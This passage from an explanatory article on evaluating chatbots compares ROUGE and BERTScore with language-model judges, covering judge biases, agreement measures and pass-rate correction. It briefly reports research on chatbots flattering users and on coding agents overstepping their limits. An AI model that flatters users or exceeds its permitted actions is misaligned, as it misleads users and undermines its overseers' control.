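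Length explains much of this. If the reference is a single word, an answer of m words that contains it scores 2/(m + 1), which falls below 0.3 once the answer reaches six words. One question asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, and the reference was "1813". A 12-word answer gave that year and the author's name, and would score 0.15. But the incorrect answer "23 episodes" scores 0.50 against the reference "24 episodes", so it passes.

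A team that relied on the ROUGE rule could easily misread the effect of a prompt change. On questions that people had typed into Google, the rule marked 7.8% of Mistral's answers as correct, while the judge marked 39.0%. The researchers then added five examples of short answers to the prompt. The new answers looked more like the references, which raised the ROUGE figure to 20.9%, but they were no more accurate, and the judge's figure fell to 35.8%.

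The study also tested whether the perplexity of a model's own answer reveals errors. It used AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, where 0.5 is chance. For Mistral on the Google questions, perplexity scored 0.85 against the ROUGE labels but only 0.58 against the judge's. (The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop, but the decline from the original figure is 31%.) Flagging longer answers scored 0.93 against the ROUGE labels and 0.63 against the judge's, which suggests that the ROUGE labels largely reflected length. Perplexity did better for Llama, scoring 0.70 against the judge's labels, so how well it detects errors depends on the model.

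BERTScore agreed with the judge less well than ROUGE did, for both models. In *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared human labels with several metrics, including a BERTScore variant that scores a reply against its source document. The variant scored 0.83 on one set of questions and 0.43 on one set of conversations, on a measure where they put chance at 0.50. On two other sets it scored about 0.7, but when they turned its scores into yes-or-no verdicts, the verdict for every reply was "hallucination". Those verdicts looked accurate only because most replies in the two sets were hallucinations.

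### Why Dropbox moved on

Dropbox encountered these problems while building Dash, an assistant that finds and answers questions about a company's files. *A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale* (Kulkarni, Bhatawdekar and Garcia, 2025) describes how the team began with BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore and embedding similarity. These metrics were useful for quick checks and caught "egregious cases" in which the model's output was far from what it should have been.

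These scores were much less useful for deciding whether an answer was good enough to release. Some answers had high ROUGE scores but did not cite a source. For example, if a 60-word reference includes a three-word citation, an answer that repeats everything else has a ROUGE-1 recall of 0.95. But someone using Dash at work may find that answer unusable, because they can't check it without the citation.

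Other answers had strong BERTScores but contained invented file names. An invented name usually looks much like the real one and takes its place in the sentence, so the two probably have similar embeddings. Dropbox also saw neatly formatted answers with factual errors in the middle of a paragraph. It does not report how often each failure occurred but describes such failures as the norm in production.

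Dropbox moved on from these scores because similarity to a reference could not show whether the facts were right, whether each claim had a proper citation, or whether the format and tone were suitable. The team used a judge model for most of these checks and made a missing citation an automatic failure that blocks a change from release.

### Where these scores still help

In a 2002 conference abstract, Papineni called BLEU "cheap, fast, and good", and it is still cheap and fast. A team can score thousands of replies on an ordinary computer after every change to its application. The same text always gets the same score, so a drop can't come from the scorer.

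Overlap scores detect gross failures well. If a faulty prompt makes the shop's chatbot return blank replies or answer in Spanish, ROUGE scores will drop sharply. Newer metrics can be worse at this. When Kim and colleagues replaced references with translations into the wrong language, BERTScore and chrF, which compares runs of characters, fell in almost every case. Two newer metrics, trained on human ratings of translations, scored higher with the wrong-language reference in 12% and 14% of cases.

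They have also worked well for ranking translation systems. In a 2018 competition that Zhang and colleagues analyzed, the correlation between systems' BLEU scores and human ratings was above 0.94 in 12 of 14 translation directions. The source sentence determines most of what a translation must contain, and averaging over many sentences cancels some of the unfair penalties. Support replies can vary much more in content and wording. Even in translation, references are becoming a weaker standard. In all three language pairs that Kim and colleagues examined from a 2024 competition, human raters scored the best system above the human reference, so making that system's output more like the reference could make it worse.

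Word overlap scores best suit narrow product tasks with one right wording, such as copying an order number or reproducing a legal notice. The format of the answer also matters a great deal. When Llama was given five examples of short answers, the ROUGE rule in *The Illusion of Progress* marked 28.1% of its answers to the Google questions as correct, close to the judge's 29.2%. But the rule would still pass "23 episodes", so a team that knows the exact wording should require an exact match. For the returns policy, a short program that rejects any reply offering a return window other than 30 days would catch reply A.

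*AI Evals* describes similarity metrics as unhelpful for judging outputs in most AI applications, except in search and recommendation, where embedding similarity helps find relevant documents. Teams can also use average similarity to check whether a product keeps producing nearly the same text.

Researchers still use these scores widely. ROUGE remains common in hallucination research, BERTScore in financial benchmarks, and both BERTScore and chrF in comparisons of translation systems. Product teams rely more on human checks and judge models, but they still encounter the older scores because many vendors of evaluation tools promote them as ready-made metrics.

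## Scoring answers with another language model

A judge model can score reply B higher than a word-overlap metric does, because it responds to the reply's meaning as well as the words it shares with a reference. The method became widely known through a 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) reports that they found strong judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat tasks. Judges are also faster and cheaper than human graders. But preference is a weaker standard than correctness, and a customer who hopes for a refund might well prefer reply A.

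### How a judge produces a score

The team writes a prompt that contains a rubric (the criteria for the verdict), any evidence the judge should use, and a slot for the reply. A program fills the slot, sends the prompt to the judge model, reads the verdict and repeats this for every test case. For the returns question, the filled-in prompt might read:

> You are checking replies from a shop's support chatbot. Decide only whether the reply is correct about returns. The shop's policy is: "Items may be returned within 30 days of purchase." A customer wrote: "I bought these headphones 40 days ago, so I can still return them, right?" The chatbot replied: "Yes, items may be returned within 60 days of purchase." First quote the part of the policy that decides the case. Then write PASS if the reply agrees with the policy, FAIL if it contradicts the policy, or NO ANSWER if it takes no position. Ignore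 length, tone and expressions of doubt.

Reply A should get FAIL, reply B PASS and reply C NO ANSWER.

The rubric here is the three verdicts and their definitions. If the prompt asked only whether the reply was good, the verdict would depend on whatever the judge model associates with good replies. *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of long financial tasks, tested a judge with and without a detailed rubric. The rubric raised the correlation between the judge's scores and those of human experts from 0.20 to 0.62. Even with the rubric, the judge scored the models' work higher than the experts did. The correlation doesn't measure this leniency, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the correlation.

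*AI Evals* recommends pass-or-fail verdicts over ratings from 1 to 5. An experiment in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) supports a similar idea. The researchers compared pairs of rules for selecting answers, first with human grades and then with judges' grades, in 48 combinations of rule pairs and answer groups. When judges rated answers on a five-point scale, their systematic error favored the rule that did worse under human grades in 29 combinations for one judge model and 21 for another. When the judges only named the type of error and a fixed table converted it to a score, the number fell to 4 for each model.

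The last step is to aggregate the verdicts, usually into the share of replies that pass. Some teams first collect several verdicts on each reply. If a judge were right 80% of the time and its errors were independent, the majority of five runs would be right 94% of the time. But repetition won't fix errors caused by the judge not having the policy, because the policy is missing from all five runs.

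Combining different judges can help more, if they make different mistakes. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, takes the median score from three judges made by different developers, so one unusually harsh judge has little influence. It also has the judges score three control answers for each case, including the correct solution and the solution to a different case. Any team could do the same with little effort, and should not use a judge that gives those two solutions similar scores.

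Different judges often make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the pooled verdict of three judges never beat the best single judge and trailed it by up to 12.8 points. That comparison favors the single judge, because the researchers picked it using the same data. Stronger evidence comes from 92 medical cases that a fourth, specialized model had misjudged. The three judges repeated its wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) describes a similar pattern among judges asked to find the step where an agent went wrong. One group tended to place the mistake early, and the other placed it late or found none, so agreement within a group overstated how reliable the judges were.

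### Single replies, pairs, references and documents

A team designing a judge has to decide how many replies it reads at once and what it checks them against.

In single scoring, the judge grades one reply at a time, as in the prompt above. In pairwise comparison, it reads two replies to the same question and picks the better one. Pairwise comparison works well for choosing between two versions of a chatbot, but it doesn't show whether either reply is good enough. If one version gives reply A and the other promises a 90-day window, the judge still picks one, even though both are wrong.

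Either kind of judge can work from the question alone. The team can also supply a reference answer, so that the judge checks for the same content in different words. Or it can supply the documents that the retrieval step found, so that the judge checks whether they support each claim. The table shows what information the judge receives in each design.

| Design | Evidence | Reply A | Reply B | Main blind spot |
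|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single scoring | None | No basis for failing it | No basis for passing it | Facts the judge doesn't know |
| Pairwise comparison | None | May win | May lose | Whether the winner is correct |
| Reference answer | "No, items may be returned within 30 days of purchase." | Fail | Pass | Correct content missing from the reference |
| Retrieved documents, current page | 30-day policy | Fail | Pass | Facts on pages that retrieval missed |
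| Retrieved documents, old page | 60-day policy | Pass | Fail | Outdated pages |

The last row can mislead teams that give the judge only the same information the chatbot had. To check whether a reply is correct as well as grounded, the team has to give the judge the current policy from a source other than the retrieval step.

### What the judge needs to see

A judge can't detect the error in reply A from the wording alone. Without the shop's policy, it might still mark the reply wrong, perhaps because 30-day windows are common, but it would then also mark the same sentence wrong for a shop that does allow 60 days. For this reason, *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), which tests judges on deliberately incomplete records, scores them on both what they flag and the reasons they give.

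Missing evidence makes judges much less accurate. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) ran the same judges with and without the source material that an answer was supposed to respect. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone, where 0.5 is chance. On one dataset, three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Providing the source made far more difference than the choice of judge, even though the most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. Even with the source, the judges' two error rates averaged more than 20%.

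One of their examples resembles reply C. Someone wanted to know what people typically pay to build another story onto their home, and the system answered that the retrieved passages did not settle the question. A judge given only this answer had no basis for telling whether the refusal was justified, and it flagged no problem in three separate runs. When the researchers added the passages, the same judge flagged the answer because one passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

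Standard judge prompts usually include the user's question and the answer, but not the policy or system prompt the chatbot was meant to follow. The shop's team would have to add the policy, though probably only the relevant part. In one test by Kumar and colleagues, a judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source still found 98% of the errors it could find with the full source. Hiding the right source among ten irrelevant documents reduced performance by 2 to 5 percentage points, and substituting a plausible but wrong document raised the number of false complaints per sound answer from 12.4 to 20.9.

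A reference answer is a good substitute for the source only when there is one right answer. It helped judges on questions of that kind, but on news summaries, where many different summaries are acceptable, adding a correct reference summary to the article removed 82% of the precision the article had provided. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* offers an explanation. It reports 26 answers that human annotators considered correct but that were marked wrong under an existing set of references. Judges with only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.291 to 0.339, while judges with retrieved facts gave them 0.645 to 0.780. Matches with a reference were much more trustworthy than mismatches. Among 624 answers, a yes-or-no judge working from references wrongly passed 5 and wrongly failed 66. If the shop's chatbot adds a correct sentence about the warranty to reply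 B, the judge can't check it against the one-line reference.

Bad verdicts do more harm when software acts on them. Some systems send the judge's complaints back to the model and have it revise its answer. In a test of whether answers obeyed explicit instructions, Kumar and colleagues gave a model feedback from a judge that had not seen the instructions. The model's original answers met 84% of the requirements, and its revised answers met 70%. When the model was told to revise without any feedback, its answers met 87%, and when it was given an accurate list of the failures, they met 90%. A judge that saw the user's request but not the other constraints, which is closer to how a company might misconfigure one, did nearly as much damage as the judge that saw no instructions.

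A small model can sometimes do the checking. For answers that stay close to their source, Kumar and colleagues found that a small model trained to test whether one text follows from another caught 92.7% of errors, while an LLM judge caught 91.5%. The small model also raised a quarter fewer false alarms. But its balanced accuracy was 0.522 on summaries, which paraphrase their sources heavily, making it close to useless for them.

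### Questions the judge cannot answer

A judge may also lack knowledge that isn't in any company document. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, had financial professionals write 160 business and finance questions with full answers. They added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from Zheng and colleagues' MT-Bench benchmark. Six models answered all 200 questions, and people gave each of the 1,200 answers three verdicts. The graders marked an answer wrong if any part of it was wrong. Five of the six models then served as judges.

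The study measures agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of cases in which judge and expert agree, and pₑ is the share in which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 80% of answers and chance alone would give 50%, kappa is 0.6. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, split by whether GPT-4o had itself answered the question correctly.

| Task and question type | No reference | GPT-4o's own answer as reference | Expert's reference |
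|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, GPT-4o answered correctly | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Pairs, GPT-4o answered wrongly | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Single answers, GPT-4o answered correctly | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Single answers, GPT-4o answered wrongly | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

Kappa depends on the mix of right and wrong answers, so comparisons along a row are safer than comparisons between rows. In the second row, GPT-4o judged worse with its own wrong answer as the reference than with no reference, and it judged well with the expert's answer. GPT-4o answered 32% of the finance questions incorrectly, so such cases were common.

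A correct reference also mattered more than a stronger judge. With expert references, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B could judge better than GPT-4o did without them. Who wrote the reference mattered less than whether it was correct. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the average kappa across the five judges was 0.69 with expert references, 0.61 with human-verified GPT-4o answers, 0.46 with no reference, and 0.21 with deliberately wrong references. Teams should therefore check their references before trusting a judge that uses them. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 reference answers supplied with the MT-Bench questions, all written by GPT-4, were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

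These judge models are old now, and newer ones can answer many more finance questions. That reduces the problem for general knowledge but not for facts like a shop's returns policy, which no model can work out. The tendency is also not limited to the models in this study. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested for it in three languages and found it.

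### How closely judges match people

Since 2023, researchers have measured how well model judges agree with people on narrower questions than which of two chat replies is better. The results vary widely even for a single judge. In *FinLFQA* (2025), GPT-4o scored answers to questions about company reports, with the reports and correct answers in its prompt. Its overall scores correlated at 0.853 with those of annotators with finance backgrounds. Its scores for whether the reports supported every claim correlated at only 0.630.

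*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tested how well newer judges could tell whether a chatbot's reply broke each of nine design rules. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with people at least 80% of the time on six of the nine. Each figure comes from only 40 comparisons, so it could easily be off by 12 points. The hardest rule to automate concerned flattery, meaning praise beyond what the user's message deserved. People agreed with each other on 90% of those cases, and Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all fell well below that. A judge with a good overall record may therefore still fail to recognize sycophantic replies.

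### Known biases and attempts to remove them

Judges also respond to features unrelated to correctness. Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that judges favor longer answers, answers in certain positions, and answers they generated themselves.

#### The order of the answers

Researchers measure position bias by showing a judge the same pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. *Ideation Arena* (2026) did this with 500 pairs of research ideas and 11 judges. Ten judges gave the same overall verdict both times in 70.6% to 92.5% of cases. The eleventh, GPT-4o, did so in 45.0%.

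Some prompts tell the judge to ignore the order of the answers. *TrustJudge* (2025), for example, tells it to make sure the order "does not influence your decision". Running every pair in both orders is more dependable. Krumdick and colleagues did this and counted conflicting verdicts as ties. This prevents either position from having an advantage overall, but it doubles the number of judge calls and doesn't produce a winner when the judge's verdict changes with the order. With GPT-4o's consistency in *Ideation Arena*, more than half the pairs would have ended as ties. Single scoring avoids the problem because the judge sees only one answer at a time.

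#### Length

Length bias is harder to isolate, because longer answers often do contain more useful information. A team can test for it by padding a correct reply with sentences that add nothing and checking whether the score rises. Many judge prompts, including the one in *TrustJudge*, include an instruction to ignore length, and some benchmarks correct for length statistically after scoring. For a support chatbot, the best protection is probably to ask the judge a narrow question. Extra length is much less likely to affect the verdict on "Does this reply agree with the policy?" than on "Which reply is more helpful and detailed?"

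#### The judge's own style

Krumdick and colleagues found that judges, on average, passed more of their own wrong answers than those of other models. The difference was largest when a judge had no reference answer or used its own answer as the reference. Expert references reduced both the errors and the difference. *FrontierFinance* left Claude Sonnet 4.6 out of part of its analysis because the corresponding judge showed significant bias toward that model.

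The usual explanation is that models prefer their own writing, but part of the effect may come from the judge not knowing the right answer. A model that gets a question wrong is likely to accept the same mistake when it grades the answer, whoever wrote it. This would explain why expert references help. Choosing a judge from another developer is a common precaution, but it may not be enough. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites later work that links the preference to how familiar the text is to the judge, and the same text can be familiar to models from different developers.

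#### Citations and authority

If reply A began "According to section 4 of our returns policy", it would be no more accurate, but it would sound as though someone had looked it up. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) lists signals of authority and a confident tone among the things that can sway a judge. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* cites a 2026 study in which judges of citations accepted claims that the cited passage did not justify. The low correlation for supporting evidence in *FinLFQA* is consistent with this, although that study did not vary the citations.

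The remedy is to give the judge the cited passage and ask whether it supports the claim. A program can confirm that section 4 exists, but not that it says 60 days. Requiring the judge to cite evidence for its own complaints also helps modestly. When Kumar and colleagues numbered the sentences of the source and had the judge cite one for each complaint, false complaints fell by about 14%, from 3.36 to 2.88 per sound answer.

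#### Hedged answers

A reply can be correct and still express doubt, for example "I'm not completely sure, but the 30-day window closed ten days ago." *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) measured how such phrases affect a judge's verdict. The researchers took 2,000 answers to factual questions and used GPT-4o to add a phrase of doubt to one copy of each and a phrase of confidence to another. People checked that the additions read naturally. The facts stayed the same, and every judge had a reference answer.

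When GPT-4o judged correct answers written by GPT-4, it passed 92.7% of them without a hedge and 73.7% with one. Its pass rate for wrong answers fell less, from 17.9% to 11.4%. Of GPT-4's 1,000 answers, 84.4% were correct. A team relying on this judge would have measured about 81% without the hedges and 64% with them, even though the facts in the answers were the same.

The size of the penalty varied widely. When the correct answers came from another system, Microsoft's "new Bing" chatbot, hedging lowered GPT-4o's pass rate by only 6.6 points. The pass rate for GPT-4's correct answers fell by 47.2 points with a small judge, Llama 3 8B, and by 3.0 points with the larger Llama 3 70B, but rose slightly with GPT-4 Turbo. Phrases of confidence had much smaller effects and usually lowered scores a little, so the bias in these judges was mostly a penalty for expressing doubt. Human graders, tested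 on 100 answers, were about equally accurate with and without the hedges.

GPT-4o was less biased against hedged answers when it compared answers in pairs, but the bias remained. Its accuracy fell from 93.3% to 88.3% when the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was plain. In another test, Llama 3 70B preferred GPT-4o's answers to those of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers only, that share fell to 22.8%.

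The researchers also tried changing the judge's prompt, which made some judges more consistent but did not solve the problem. The returns prompt's instruction to ignore doubt may therefore be less effective than it looks. The five judges in this study date from 2024 or earlier, so a team using a newer one would need to measure the effect itself. It can do this by adding "I think" to 50 correct replies and counting how many verdicts change. If many do, repeatedly choosing the chatbot prompt with the best judge score will gradually remove expressions of doubt from the chatbot's replies, including justified ones.

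### Judging research proposals

Some outputs, such as draft plans and research suggestions, have no policy or reference answer to check against. They have to be judged on whether their ideas are good, often before anyone can try them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this kind of judgment on proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Pairs of researchers discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher on a five-point scale.

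The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the researcher's preferred proposal 60% of the time. People did so an estimated 77% of the time. Nearly all the other models scored within the range that guessing could produce, even though the test contains only the clearer cases. The human figure is rough because, for many pairs, no second researcher had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues compared scores from different people. On the 50 pairs they could check directly, agreement was 83%.

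The labels are opinions, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with others' preferences only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. A commenter on the forum LessWrong doubted that *TASTE* gave participants enough resources to form a considered opinion. That concern seems fair, since the researchers had about six minutes per proposal in the individual round. Still, people who discussed the proposals and felt sure of their views agreed fairly well, and the models did not predict those views.

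Known biases explain part of the gap. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders, but the models most affected by order still tended to do worse. Scoring each proposal separately didn't help either, with Fable 5 reaching 58% accuracy. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions in the rubric not to. Removing that question raised accuracy by 17 points, but in a test of only 18 pairs. More reasoning raised Fable 5's accuracy from 48% to 60% but did not consistently help the other models.

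Training on expert judgments may work better than prompting. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) had scientists rate research ideas for novelty, feasibility and probability. A judge built on OpenAI's o4-mini matched their preferences between 41% and 55% of the time, depending on the criterion. A smaller model the researchers trained on such ratings reached 62% to 69% in biology. Few product teams have thousands of expert ratings, so most still need people to make the final choice in open-ended work like this.

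### How Dropbox built its judge

Dropbox's judge for Dash has an easier task, because Dash answers questions from documents. Kulkarni and colleagues describe a reusable prompt that contains the user's question, Dash's answer, the source text when there is one, and sometimes a reference answer that Dash is not given. The judge uses this prompt to check whether the answer addresses the question, whether the source supports every factual claim, and whether the writing is clear, well formatted and consistent in tone.

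The judge returns a separate score for each quality and a short explanation. In the published sample, an answer gets 4 for factual accuracy, 5 for clarity and 1 for citations, because it cites a source that the judge could not find in the material supplied.

Dropbox blocks changes that lead to missing citations or fall outside numerical limits on some measurements, such as an F1 score of at least 0.85 for finding the right sources. Scores for tone, formatting and narrative quality only go onto a dashboard. This division is sensible because a judge's scores are hardest to check on these softer qualities.

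Dropbox automatically runs about 150 standard questions whenever an engineer proposes a change, and the results arrive in under ten minutes. The set includes questions in other languages and questions whose answers aren't in the documents. After release, the same language model judge scores a sample of live traffic. Dropbox uses specialized judges for some languages and technical fields.

To check the judge, people label a sample of outputs by hand every few weeks and compare their labels with the judge's scores. If the two no longer agree, they change the judge's prompt or model. The team's engineers also read 5–10% of the test answers before each release. When an answer fails, they check whether the judge scored it wrongly, among other possible causes.

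Dropbox has not published how often its judge agrees with people, so outsiders can't tell how well this design works. It does avoid several of the problems above, because the judge has the source text, scores one answer at a time, and sometimes has a reference answer. It is weak when a source page is outdated, since only the reference answer or a human reader can catch that mistake.

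## Measuring the errors of a judge model

A pass rate from a judge model includes the judge's mistakes. To measure them, a team has to compare some of the verdicts with ground truth, usually by having people label the same replies. Many teams instead check whether their graders agree with each other, which takes less work but doesn't catch mistakes that the graders share.

### Agreement and accuracy

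Two judge models that both have the shop's outdated policy page will agree that reply A should pass, and both will be wrong.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated how much evidence agreement between judges provides. They built ten judges from five small open models, with two prompts each, and had them pick the better answer in each of 1,133 pairs where the better answer was known. The average correlation ρ between two judges' errors was 0.21. By the formula n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges, ten such judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agree.

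The more accurate judges had more strongly correlated errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. By the same formula, the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was 93.3% accurate, hardly better than one of them alone.

Agreement between judge models shows whether a prompt is clear. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco et al., 2026) describes how the bank Nubank used it this way, comparing the verdicts of seven models with Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance. With a short handwritten prompt, most pairs of models barely agreed. After software rewrote the prompt to fit human labels, GPT-5 and o3 reached a kappa of 0.950, so the new prompt evidently left less room for interpretation. But GPT-4.1-mini, the model used to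 develop the new prompt, matched the human labels in only 82% of cases.

### When most answers pass

Comparing a judge's verdicts with people's is better, but the percentage that match can still mislead. Suppose the shop's staff label 100 replies, 90 as good and 10 as bad, and the team tries two judges on them.

| Judge | Good replies passed | Bad replies passed | Agreement with staff | Kappa | NDR |
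|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 90 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Checks the policy | 81 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 89% | 0.53 | 0.70 |

If the team compared the judges by raw agreement, it would choose the one that never finds a bad reply. Kappa corrects this by accounting for the agreement expected by chance. The policy-checking judge passes 83% of replies and the staff pass 90%, so chance alone would produce agreement of 0.83 × 0.90 + 0.17 × 0.10 = 0.764. Kappa is then (0.89 − 0.764) / (1 − 0.764), or 0.53.

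Nubank ran into this problem with a judge that checked how its support agent verified customers' input. Always giving the most common label would have been 77.8% accurate on the test set. The judge was 68.9% accurate with the handwritten prompt and 88.9% accurate with the rewritten one. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the handwritten prompt did harm. Accuracy alone can't establish that, because the policy-checking judge in the table is also less accurate than constant guessing but clearly more useful. The test set was also tiny, with 27 cases (30% of 90).

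But kappa still depends on the mix of good and bad replies. On a set with 50 of each, the policy-checking judge would have a kappa of 0.70 instead of 0.53 with the same error rates. When one label is very rare, kappa can fall to zero or below despite high agreement. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of extracting legal reasoning from court decisions, reports a kappa of −0.11 for ratings that matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which tests whether coding agents overstep their limits, one judge had a kappa of 0.85 for one kind of violation and just below zero for two rare kinds.

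The net detection rate (NDR) avoids this dependence. It is the true-positive rate (TPR) minus the false-positive rate (FPR). If "positive" means that the judge passes a reply, TPR is the share of good replies it passes and FPR is the share of bad replies it passes. The policy-checking judge has an NDR of 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70. NDR is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that guesses. The statistician W. J. Youden proposed the measure for medical tests in 1950, and many papers call it Youden's J. NDR equals 2 × balanced accuracy − 1, so the judges that Kumar and colleagues tested without source material had NDRs of only 0.13 to 0.17.

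*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing judges this way. In one of its cases, 83 of 1,000 responses broke a rule. One judge caught 63 of the 83 and raised 133 false alarms, while another caught 47 and raised 69. The second judge scored higher on accuracy and F1, but the first scored higher on NDR, 0.61 to 0.49. The first is better for measuring whether one version of a product breaks the rule more often than another. If a person has to read every flagged response, the second might still be better, because it raises about half as many false alarms.

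### From the dashboard to the true pass rate

NDR also determines how far a dashboard can be trusted. Let p be the share of replies that are truly good. The judge passes TPR × p of all replies correctly and FPR × (1 − p) by mistake. The expected pass rate on the dashboard, y, is the sum:

y = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p) = FPR + (TPR − FPR)p.

Solving for p gives the true rate:

p = (y − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

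Suppose 70% of the shop's replies are good, and the judge passes 90% of good replies and 40% of bad ones. Its NDR is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.5, and the dashboard shows 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 75%. If a new prompt raises the share of good replies to 80%, the dashboard shows 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 80%. The true gain of 10 points appears as 5, because the measured change is the true change multiplied by the NDR. Detecting a five-point difference in an A/B test takes roughly four times as many conversations as detecting a ten-point one.

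The dashboard's score matches the chatbot's true accuracy when that accuracy is 80%. It overstates lower accuracies and understates higher ones. A chatbot that was always wrong would score 40%, and one that was always right would score 90%.

### What the correction costs

The inversion formula is an old one from disease screening, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judge models and work out how uncertain the corrected figure is. The team estimates TPR from m₁ replies that people have labeled good and FPR from m₀ replies that they have labeled bad. With n further replies scored by the judge, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

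[y(1 − y)/n + (1 − p)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + p² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / NDR².

The three terms in the brackets come from the limited numbers of judged replies, labeled bad replies, and labeled good replies. Dividing by NDR² makes all three terms larger. At an NDR of 0.5, the variance is four times the sum in the brackets, so the margin of error doubles.

If the shop's judge has scored 1,000 replies and people have labeled 100 good and 100 bad ones, the corrected pass rate is 70%, give or take 11 points. The uncorrected rate is 75%, give or take 3 points, a narrower range that excludes the true value. The corrected rate's margin stays at about 10 points no matter how many more replies the judge scores.

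If the team had ignored the judge and used its 200 human labels on random replies, the margin would have been about 6 points. Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge equally accurate on good and bad replies must be right at least 85% of the time (an NDR of about 0.71) before its corrected score can be more precise than a score from the same number of human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark. A less accurate judge can still save work if the team reuses the same labels to correct scores for many versions of the chatbot.

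If a team keeps editing the judge's prompt until it fits a set of labels, the error rates measured on those labels will be lower than the judge's error rates on new replies. *AI Evals* therefore recommends labeling 100 to 200 examples for each kind of failure and setting aside 40–45% of them for a single final test, ideally with 30 to 50 good and 30 to 50 bad examples. A test of that size is large enough to identify a useless judge but too small to correct a dashboard's figures accurately, because with 50 bad replies, a measured FPR of 40% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

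### When the error rates change

The correction still works if the share of good replies changes, because neither TPR nor FPR depends on it, but it fails if the judge's error rates change. Suppose a new prompt makes the chatbot's wrong answers sound more official, and the judge now passes 50% of them instead of 40%. The true pass rate is still 70%, but the dashboard rises from 75% to 78%. Correcting with the old error rates gives (0.78 − 0.40) / 0.50 = 76%. The team sees a six-point gain when nothing has improved, twice the false gain on the uncorrected dashboard.

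*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a much worse case with real models. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on a set of biology questions, but the judge, Mistral Large, had an NDR of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. The judge's raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points behind. Estimating the error rates separately for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

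An alternative called PPI++ estimates each model's quality from human labels of its own answers and uses the judge only to adjust that estimate. The adjustment shrinks when the judge is uninformative. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of 14.9 points was three times the true gap. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's NDR for each model and weakening the conclusion if the values are low or far apart. The shop would therefore label replies from both the old and the new prompt before comparing the prompts.

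The judge can also change, for example when its provider updates the model. A drop in scores could then come from either the chatbot or the judge. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two by having the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of replies that people have already labeled. Because the replies never change, a lasting shift in their scores must come from the judge. In 60 runs with a real change of judge version, the method always detected the change and never attributed it to the chatbot. It also identified a stricter judge prompt in 110 of 120 runs. By contrast, a common test that teams repeat whenever a new score arrives raised false alarms in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

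However, a fixed set can't reveal the problem with official-sounding answers, because only the new replies mislead the judge and it would score the old ones as before. To detect the problem, people have to keep labeling new replies.

### The audits at Meta

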